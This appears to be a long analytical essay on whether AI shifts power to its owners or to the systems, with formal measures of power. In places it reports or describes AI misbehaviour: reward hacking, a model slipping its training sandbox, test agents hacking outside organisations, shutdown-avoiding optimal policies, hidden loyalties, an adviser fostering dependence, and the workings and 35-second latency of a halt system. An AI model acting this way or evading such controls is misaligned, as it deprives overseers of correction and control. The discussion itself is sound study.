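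## Whether power passes to machines or to the people who run them

Doctors who can't manage without AI have lost some power over diagnoses, but that power may have passed to the AI system, the hospital that bought it, the company that built it, or nobody. Tracing an automated refusal back to its sources shows how many parties contributed to it, though the people who receive one often blame "the computer".

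### One refused claim

Suppose a cleaner called Dana claims housing benefit. Her employer pays her £900 every four weeks, so once a year she gets two payments in the same calendar month. The benefits agency's software counts her income for that month as £1,800, which is over the £1,200 limit, and refuses the claim. Her average income over the year is £975 a month, which is below the limit. A clerk notices the problem but has no way to enter a different income, and sends the refusal letter.

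The clerk had almost no power over the result, but the company that wrote the software had more. The agency had asked it to check "monthly income", and a programmer decided to count by calendar month, though averaging over a year would have been just as easy. The agency could have caught the problem in testing, ordered a correction or let clerks enter an income by hand. Parliament could have defined income in the law, which would have bound both the agency and the company.

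The software meets the first of the four tests for a transfer of power, because Dana would have received her money if its output had been different. But the same payments always produce the same total, so the output could have differed only if somebody had changed the program. The power that the clerk lost therefore went to other people.

Nobody may also have gained power. Suppose the software company has gone bankrupt, nobody at the agency understands the program, and Parliament needs a year to amend the law. Then nobody can change Dana's result this month, but Parliament could change it next year, so who has power over a decision can depend on how soon it has to change.

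The agency might later replace the program with an AI agent that reads claimants' letters, chooses which documents to request, and judges what counts as income. Nobody at the agency or the developer would have chosen the agent's answer in Dana's case or could easily have predicted it. Writers on AI disagree about whether this would give the agent power of its own.

### The case that owners and governments gain the power

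Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that a machine can settle a dispute between people in favour of whoever installs it. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick, who made harvesting machines in Chicago, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his foundry. Unskilled workers could operate them, but the castings were worse and cost more. McCormick gave up the machines after three years, but by then he had used them to replace the skilled moulders who had organised the union, which Winner says was the machines' real purpose.

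Owners can also gain power without planning to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. Winner did not believe that anyone had plotted against the small growers, but the machine still helped large growers and hurt small ones.

In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who exercise power through AI must have good aims, be the right people to hold that power, and use it in the right way. If a contractor's programmer decided what counted as "income", correcting the arithmetic would get Dana her money but would not justify letting a contractor decide who gets public benefits.

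*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers an extreme case, in which a few people use AI to seize a state. People who seize a state have always needed many helpers, who can refuse, as the KGB's Alpha unit did in 1991. AI systems could replace those helpers. Davidson and his co-authors worry about leaders who fill the government or army with AI systems loyal to them personally, and about small groups that have sole access to the most capable systems. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into a system before selling it, which would give the developer power over a system that someone else owns. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

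Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so this part of the argument is a forecast. But AI companies already control much of what outsiders can learn about them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Some laws on independent auditing are emerging, but for now evaluators have access only if a company grants it.

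### The case that AI remains a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their working time specifying what it should do and supervising it.

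Many of the controls they recommend are ordinary engineering and management, such as restricting a system's permissions, auditing its results and installing fail-safes. These can work even if the system has the wrong aims. For example, the benefits agency could let its agent approve claims but not refuse them. A tribunal could check Dana's payslips and overturn the refusal of her claim without knowing how the agent works.

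The weakness of this view is that it depends on controls working in practice. Poland's clerks could overrule their software but hardly ever did. A restriction on refusals would do little for Dana if a clerk had 72 seconds to confirm each refusal.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified what their view depends on in a joint statement with several members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. Both sides agreed that an AI system able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it would arrive soon. Progress in 2026 has made that forecast harder to defend, but their advice about controls doesn't depend on it.

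Someone can hold this view and still believe that AI gives its owners more power, since a tool strengthens whoever uses it. The disagreement is over whether courts, regulators and competitors can keep those owners in check.

### The case that AI systems are becoming actors

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. In their view, these systems qualify because they decide important outcomes, coordinate activity on a large scale, and shape what people want and can choose. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or should count as legal persons. They point out that states and companies are actors too, and nobody thinks that those have human qualities.

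Their best argument is that the law has gaps. Legislators treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and none of these categories fully covers it. Data protection law, for instance, gives rights to individuals. Dana could use those rights to contest her refusal, but her case might never reveal that the agent had misread thousands of other claims the same way. Courts also expect officials to give reasons for their decisions, and an official who relied on the agent may not know the reasons. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a system of checks and balances among all four actors, like the separation of powers in a constitution.

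The gaps are real, but they don't show that AI systems hold power. *The Digital Gorilla*'s examples include systems that screen job applicants and determine loan approvals, and an employer or a bank can replace those. Unlike today's AI systems, a company owns property, hires lawyers and keeps operating when one of its managers objects. The benefits agent runs on computers that the agency or its supplier pays for, and either can stop paying. If the law treated the agent as an actor, the agency might also use the agent as an excuse, much as SCHUFA said that the lenders had made the decisions.

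An AI system would have a much better claim to be an actor if its owner wanted to stop it and couldn't.

### Two companies that stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most advanced models in 2026. OpenAI paused work for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also decided that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level.

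A second pause followed in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and some other work on its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

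OpenAI has since built a central halt system called Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce output. If someone stops the job, Control Room denies its later requests, whether or not the model cooperates. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. The Insider adds that if Control Room fails, frontier research models can't produce output until it is working again.

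The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, so they don't include the time people take to decide. In September, indecision was a large part of the problem. OpenAI's partial answer is to have another AI model watch each frontier training run, with delegated authority to order a stop.

Stopping a training run may also be easier than containing one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reduced its training systems' connections to the internet but kept some for uses such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents the company assigned to look for weaknesses found ways to get limited internet access through almost every remaining service.

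Anthropic delayed training its next model as a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off the first stage by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

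The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

These cases are good evidence that the companies' managers could still stop their systems when they chose to, which counts against the view that today's most advanced models are independent actors. But defenders of the owner view worry that no one else could make the managers stop, and these cases don't show that anyone could.

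### What one company's delay can change

Being able to stop a system is little use to managers who believe they must keep it running. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that paused alone for a year could therefore expect competitors to overtake it.

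Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies had slowed some of their work or releases but neither was stopping. The companies also help create the pressure they describe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead encourage its rivals to race too. Amodei responds to such criticism by arguing that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards safer practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers.

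Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Six weeks may make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for three measures.

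| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Developers wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

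Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to observe the longer one. The estimates for both waiting periods assume that developers continue to observe them while progress accelerates.

Postponing the training run achieves so little partly because research continues in the meantime. A 42-day delay to the run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The estimates for the waiting periods are also very uncertain, and all of them depend on a particular theory of how AI speeds up its own development. The ranking seems more reliable than the numbers, because a rule that keeps new models out of research acts directly on the process that is speeding up.

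Anthropic's managers have a great deal of power over when their next model starts training, but little over when dangerous AI arrives. No machine has taken that second power from them. Several companies could exercise it together, or a government could by making them all wait. Lifland thinks even this would not be enough, and wants the United States to pause AI research and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei believes that pausing is neither possible nor desirable. As long as governments don't act, nobody is using the power to slow the whole field.

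### How often AI systems cheat

Owners may also fail to get what they ask for from a system they could switch off at any time. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which covers 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

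Gray Swan explains the behaviour as a product of training. If developers reward a model for passing a check, it can learn to pass the check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its warning that even low rates add up, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. At 0.8 per cent per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would cheat at least once with probability

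1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55 per cent.

This assumes that ordinary work offers the same temptations as the tests, which it may not.

The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, compared with 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tests. Grok cheated 78 per cent of the time on CheatBench. A co-author of the benchmark said that simple instructions like "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the cheating. So we can't infer from the exact figures how often a model would cheat at a particular company, but both tests found large differences between models. Developers seem able to reduce cheating a great deal, and customers can choose a model that cheats less.

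Some models have done more serious things. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies during tests of their hacking abilities. A model that attacks the wrong target in such a test has gone beyond its instructions, but the developer gave it the task of hacking.

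### Why disobedience is not yet power

A machine can do something people didn't want without having power over them. When a lift stops at the wrong floor, someone repairs it or people take the stairs. The OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot had gone beyond what its developers allowed, but they shut it down within three hours.

A machine that disobeys its owner can reduce the owner's power without gaining any itself. If the benefits agency tells its agent to average people's income and the agent does so only sometimes, the agency has lost some control over who gets benefits. If the mistakes are random, some claimants get too much and others too little, but no one gains the control the agency lost.

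Nor does a system need to disobey to have power. SCHUFA's scores settled loans while doing exactly what SCHUFA had designed them to do.

Disobedience gives a system power only if important decisions depend on its output, its departures from instructions push in a consistent direction, and it keeps settling those decisions after people notice and try to correct it. Most of the cheating in the tests does not meet the last condition, since a developer who discovers it can discard the result or retrain the model.

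A system could become hard to correct by escaping its owner's control. Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to create persistent botnets, which are networks of computers taken over without their owners' knowledge, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. An agent running on a botnet would not need Control Room's permission to produce output, so OpenAI could not stop it in 35 seconds, or perhaps at all. None of the incidents to date has gone that far.

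A system could also become hard to correct without escaping or resisting anyone. Suppose the benefits agency trains its agent to close claims within ten days, and the agent learns to refuse any claim that is missing a payslip instead of asking for one. Dana loses her benefit because her claim is missing a payslip. A year later, an auditor checks 100 refusals and finds that 30 were wrong.

If the agency retrains the agent, then the agency had the power to prevent these refusals and used it late. If a minister keeps the agent because the ten-day figures look good, the minister is responsible for the refusals that follow. But the agency may have dismissed its clerks and stored its records in a form that no other system can read. If it then tries to replace or retrain the agent and fails, and nobody else can do it either, the agent will keep deciding claims in a way that everyone with the right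 to decide them has rejected.

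## How to define and calculate who holds power

An AI agent that decided benefits claims and that nobody could correct would clearly have power over those claims. In most cases, it is harder to tell who holds power because people and AI systems both affect the decision. Researchers have proposed two main ways to calculate how much power each has. One counts whose votes can settle a group's decision, and the other works out which goals a person can still reach. Both treat power as the ability to affect the outcome.

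### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats the loss of human power as a change in who can settle a group's decisions. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle the outcome if all its members agree, such as the fifty bank managers who could have saved human underwriting. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could no longer settle the outcome after losing any one member.

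Suppose five people at a bank decide on its largest loans by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things over time:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed, which in this example means which groups of members can settle a decision;
- how many members a minimal coalition needs;
- how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

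They also describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's part in decisions. In human disenfranchisement, people lose their places. If the bank cuts its committee from five people to three, two people can settle a decision that used to need three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain places. If the bank replaces two of the five people with AI systems, a minimal coalition still needs three members, but only one of the ten possible minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. The third way, agenda control, requires no change to the committee's membership.

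In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point where people can no longer recover their power. The condition doesn't mention machines, so a committee whose human chair decided everything alone would also meet it. An auditor would therefore have to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

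Gafni (2025) gives a reason to expect such an arrangement to last. The paper studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. In one case, where members' preferences are independent and unbiased, a dictatorship is the only rule that no vote can replace. But the end state is permanent only if the last coalition also controls whoever sets the rules. A bank's board, for example, could abolish its loan committee even if the committee objected.

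### Counting the votes that change a result

The Banzhaf index measures how much power each member has, which a list of coalitions doesn't show. It counts how often each member's vote changes the result. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965 to argue that a county board in New York gave some towns votes that could never change the result.

To calculate the index, an auditor lists every group with enough votes to win and finds the members whose departure would make it lose. Each such departure is called a swing, and a member's power is their share of all the swings. On the bank's original committee, each of the five people has one fifth of the power.

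Now suppose the bank replaces two of them with copies of one AI system, and the copies always vote together. They form a bloc with two votes, and three votes still win.

| Winning group | Number of such groups | Votes | Who could make it lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bloc and one person | 3 | 3 | The bloc or the person |
| The bloc and two people | 3 | 4 | The bloc |
| The bloc and three people | 1 | 5 | Nobody |
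| Three people without the bloc | 1 | 3 | Any of the three |

The bloc has six of the twelve swings and each person has two. So the bloc has 40 per cent of the votes but 50 per cent of the power, and each person has one sixth of the power.

The index only divides power into shares, so it understates what the people have lost. If every member is equally likely to vote either way, a person on the original committee changes the result 37.5 per cent of the time, when the other four split evenly. With the bloc on the committee, this falls to 25 per cent, because a person changes the result only when both of the other people oppose the bloc. The bloc changes the result 75 per cent of the time, whenever the three people disagree among themselves.

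The three people can still defeat the bloc if they all agree. If the bank replaces another person with a third copy, the bloc has three of the five votes and therefore all the power. The committee has then reached the end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe, even though people still cast two votes.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure. Requiring only one person would do little. In the example, a committee with two copies of the system meets that requirement, yet the bloc still has half the power. Counting all copies of a system as one member with one vote would limit the bloc more directly.

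Copies of one system seem to vote together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 language models to approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking whether a program was correct. They then estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means two models err independently and 1 means they err together. Between repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Between openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

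A bank that bought its two AI members from different developers would therefore gain some independence, but not all of it. If the two AI members agree in a share *a* of cases, a person's chance of changing the result is

1/2 − a/4.

If two systems had a correlation of 0.6 and each was equally likely to vote either way, they would agree about 70 per cent of the time. A person's chance would then be about 32 per cent, roughly midway between the figures for a bloc and for independent members. However, Li and Hai gave every model the same items. Systems that received different documents about a loan might agree less often.

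A more basic objection to the Banzhaf index is that it treats real votes as coin tosses. If the three people on the committee agree on 90 per cent of loans, the bloc changes the result in only 10 per cent of cases, not the 75 per cent the index gives. Records of actual votes better show who decides at this bank today. The index is more useful for judging the committee's rules before anyone knows who will sit on it or what they will disagree about.

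Few AI systems have a formal vote. But two human members who ask the same chatbot about each loan and follow its answer form the same bloc as the two copies. The committee's membership list would still show five people, each with a fifth of the power. To find the bloc, an auditor would have to check what determines each vote as well as who casts it.

### Deciding a vote by setting the agenda

An AI system can also determine the result of a vote without influencing any voter. Suppose three directors are deciding how the bank will handle small loans, and an AI assistant prepares the agenda. The directors can keep human underwriters, let software decide with human review (the "mixed" option), or fully automate the decisions.

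| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Human | Mixed | Automatic |
| George | Mixed | Automatic | Human |
| Hana | Automatic | Human | Mixed |

Hana puts the mixed option last because the bank would have to pay for both software and reviewers. Farah and Hana prefer human to mixed, Farah and George prefer mixed to automatic, and George and Hana prefer automatic to human. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two of the three directors would have preferred another.

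Suppose the directors vote first on two of the options, and then on the winner against the third. If human and mixed come first, human wins and then loses to automatic. If mixed and automatic come first, mixed wins and then loses to human. The option that the assistant saves for the second vote always wins, so the assistant can choose the result by choosing the order. If the directors all vote tactically, taking the second vote into account in the first, a different option wins, but the order still determines which.

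Any two of the three directors can always carry a vote, so the Banzhaf index gives each director a third of the power and the assistant none. Measures that count only votes are seriously limited because they miss control of the agenda, which an audit would have to examine separately.

The order matters only when preferences form a circle, which may be uncommon. Three directors can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these form a circle. In the rest, one option beats both of the others and wins in any order. Circles also can't arise when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, covers this condition. If Hana preferred mixed to human, the directors' preferences would be single-peaked on a scale from least to most automation, and mixed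 would always win.

Leaving an option out is much more powerful than changing the order. Even if Hana changes her mind, the assistant can drop the mixed option from the agenda, and George and Hana will then vote for full automation over human underwriters. An assistant that is allowed to leave out one of three options can always change the result by leaving out the one that would have won. An auditor could test for this by restoring the missing options and asking the directors to vote again.

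### Counting the outcomes a person can reach

Most people affected by a bank's software don't sit on its committees, so measures of voting power don't apply to them. Other researchers define power as the ability to bring about different outcomes.

Suppose a borrower can press one of four buttons on the bank's website, each of which leads to a different loan. The bank's software then decides to show her only two. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have a measure of this kind of loss, which they call empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to it by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what the agent later senses. In simplified notation,

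empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is the person's action and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much an observer who knew one would learn about the other. The maximum covers every way in which the person might choose her actions. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

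If each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The borrower has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits with four loans and log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit with two. If the website arranges the wrong one of the two loans 10 per cent of the time, her empowerment falls further, to about 0.53 bits, because her choice no longer fully determines which loan she gets.

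Empowerment doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so losing the two cheapest loans lowers the borrower's score by the same amount as losing two that nobody would take.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the calculation. They wanted to know whether capable AI agents would tend to seek power, and proved that in many simplified environments most goals make it best to keep options open. In those environments, this often means avoiding shutdown. Their measure, which they write as POWER, can also describe a person:

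POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state of the world. V*<sub>R</sub> is the highest total reward the person could collect from her present state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for her present state, because she can't control where she starts, and the factor in front keeps the total on a fixed scale. E is the average over many possible goals.

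Suppose each loan is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the borrower, and she keeps the one she picks. Her POWER is the average value of the best loan available, which is n/(n + 1) for n loans. It is 0.80 with four loans, 0.67 with two and 0.50 with one.

Someone with no choice still scores 0.50 because the formula measures how well she can expect to do, and even a loan the bank imposes on her is worth something on average.

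The score also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to reach a dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues argue that a state with more options has more POWER for most sets of goals. When they swap the rewards between states in every possible way, the state with more options has more POWER in at least half of the resulting sets, excluding ties. This supports general claims about which states give more power, but an auditor can't use it to work out which goals a particular borrower has.

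### Measuring whether people can reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from how people actually behave. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what she expects others to do. Her power is then

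I = log<sub>2</sub> (C<sub>1</sub><sup>ζ</sup> + C<sub>2</sub><sup>ζ</sup> + … + C<sub>n</sub><sup>ζ</sup>).

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a few reliable options can give more power than many doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. If the borrower is certain to get whichever of four loans she wants, her power is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she has only a 70 per cent chance of getting the one she wants, her power is log<sub>2</sub> (4 × 0.7²), or 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit she would have with two certain options.

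Longer menus can therefore reduce power, because people make more mistakes when they choose from them. For one standard model of mistakes, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about

(e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has about 19 options. At that length, though, she would choose the right one only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent on a menu of two. Many people would prefer the shorter menu, so a higher score doesn't always mean an arrangement that they would choose.

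Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of many people into one figure, in a way that gives most weight to those who have least:

P = −log<sub>2</sub> (2<sup>−ξI₁</sup> + 2<sup>−ξI₂</sup> + …).

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their combined score is about −0.09. The average is 2 bits in both cases, so it would hide this difference, which matters if AI gives managers more options and their staff fewer.

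The formula is meant as a goal for AI systems to pursue. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system would usually let people pause it but would often disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. The system might also gain more power than it gave to people, for example if it made discoveries that only it could understand. The score could rise while this happened, since it counts only human power. An auditor checking whether power had shifted would have to calculate the machine's power as well.

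### An adviser that builds dependence

Someone can keep all her options and still stop deciding between them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with an AI adviser that can only send messages. A person follows its advice in a share ε of cases, and in the rest does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes after each message:

ε<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

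where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades.

Oberman's disempowerment index is what she could have achieved from the start without the adviser, minus what she can now expect to achieve. It judges both by what she originally wanted. The loss has three parts:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice.

Displacement is the harm from advice she has already followed, such as leaving a good job. The lost guarantee is what she could achieve alone from now on, minus what she could still be sure of achieving if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. The credit is how much better the actual advice is than the worst possible advice.

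Suppose she values practising the piano at 1 a day and watching television at 0, and would practise every day if left alone. She now follows the adviser's recommendation on 30 per cent of days. A bad adviser could make her skip practice on those days, so the value she can be sure of falls by 0.3, from 1 to an average of 0.7 a day. If the adviser actually tells her to practise, a credit of 0.3 cancels that loss and the index is zero.

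The index therefore shows no loss when the adviser is kind, even though the guarantee has shrunk. The same disagreement arises over Pettit's kind ruler, who could interfere but never does. Oberman takes the guarantee from Pettit's idea of freedom, so it captures domination, but the credit then cancels this out. It would be better to report the guarantee and the credit separately, because an adviser's owner can change its behaviour faster than the person it advises can relearn to ignore it.

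Oberman also calculates when an adviser rewarded for the user's approval would gain from building reliance. In one example, a message that builds dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points because it is slightly less helpful. It also raises ε by about 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round because people who rely on an adviser question it less. Each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. If the adviser sends the message at the start of a 15-round conversation, the later gains total about 0.097 points, less than the initial loss. In a 16-round conversation they total about 0.102 points, so the adviser gains overall.

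The numbers are invented, but they show why short test conversations might not reveal how an adviser behaves in long ones. Oberman finds that resetting the adviser's influence often enough can remove its incentive to make people dependent on it. A fixed cap on its influence limits how much of their guarantee people lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice people have already followed.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as Amira did when she checked the chatbot's figures and ignored its recommendation. It also always compares the person with her original self, even if she has since lost the skill to manage alone. For example, if she has forgotten how to read music, taking the adviser away won't restore that ability.

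### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

All of these measures depend on assumptions about what people know. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could in principle do almost anything, but has gained very little power because they don't know what the buttons do.

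To see how each measure handles this, suppose the bank removes the labels from the four buttons on the borrower's website, so that she has to press one at random.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labelled buttons | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Two labelled buttons | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| One button | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Four unlabelled buttons | 2 bits | 0.80 | −2 bits |

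Empowerment doesn't change, because each button still leads to a different loan. POWER doesn't change either, because the formula assumes that she acts perfectly. Oberman's index has the same weakness, since it assumes that she knows her own best plan. Heitzig and Potham's measure falls sharply, because she now has only a one-in-four chance of getting the loan she wants. (Their full version can't fall below zero, because it also counts a goal that she has already reached.)

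Turner and colleagues recognise the problem. They point out that some plan would lead any reader to buy a winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't mean the reader has the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the perfect plan with the best one the person knows about. With this change, the borrower's POWER falls to 0.50 when the labels disappear, the same as if she had no choice.

Working controls can also be useless if they are wired wrongly. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) consider an interface on which every attempt to reach one goal brings about another. The person never gets what she wants, even though the link between her actions and the results is so reliable that an observer who knew the wiring could tell exactly what she wanted. They prove that a high score on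 Heitzig and Potham's measure guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any ability to reach goals. In their simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

This is a good reason to prefer measures based on reaching goals. People can often learn how a badly labelled control works by trying it, so the borrower's position would improve if she could cancel a loan and press another button. She couldn't do that with a decision she makes only once, such as whether to have an operation.

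Measures based on goals need more information, however, because somebody has to decide which goals to include and predict how people would pursue them. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate list of goals, or model of behaviour, could make people look more powerful than they are. If a bank left "a loan with a guarantor" off its list, for example, the measure would not register any loss of power when the bank's software stopped offering one. So far the calculations are practical only for very small examples, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger ones to later work.

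### When a machine changes what people want

Like Chin and colleagues, Mueller and Snell (2026) define control in terms of goals, as the "setting and getting" of them. The measures described so far mostly concern getting, so they may show no change if an AI system changes the goals themselves.

Suppose the bank's assistant persuades George and Farah that full automation is best, and all three directors vote for it. Each director still has one vote, any two can still settle the decision, and the full list of options was on the agenda, so the voting measures do not change. Heitzig and Potham's measure may not change either, because it counts the goals people could reach, regardless of which goals they actually have. Sharma and colleagues would count the change as disempowering if the assistant had substituted its own value judgements for the directors'.

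Oberman deals with the problem by holding the person's original wants fixed and leaving changes in them to later work. But people often have good reasons to change their minds. If the adviser persuades the pianist to stop practising because she has injured her wrist, judging the outcome by her original wants would count good advice as a loss. Using her new wants instead would count a successful deception as no loss if the adviser had persuaded her with a lie. A formula that uses only her wants before and after can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how her mind changed.

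An experiment could reveal some of this. The bank could randomly assign the assistant to argue for or against full automation in each briefing, while giving the directors the same facts each time. Directors who weighed the facts for themselves would usually vote the same way whichever briefing they read. If two of the three directors voted for whatever their briefing favoured, the assistant would in effect control two of the three votes, and the Banzhaf index would assign it all the power.

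## How to measure the shift in real organisations

Few organisations could run an experiment like the one with the directors' briefings, but many already count how much their staff use AI. By mid-August 2026, for example, the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents that would have cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures don't separate use that empowers people from use that displaces them. When AI writes 100 per cent of a team's code, the team may be building exactly the software it wants, much faster than before, or it may be approving code that nobody on the team understands.

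Heavy use of AI can go with more human control. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experts delegated more per instruction than novices and succeeded more often. One reader of the disempowerment post makes a similar point about pianos, arguing that relying on one adds to people's power because it lets them compose music they could never work out with their voice alone.

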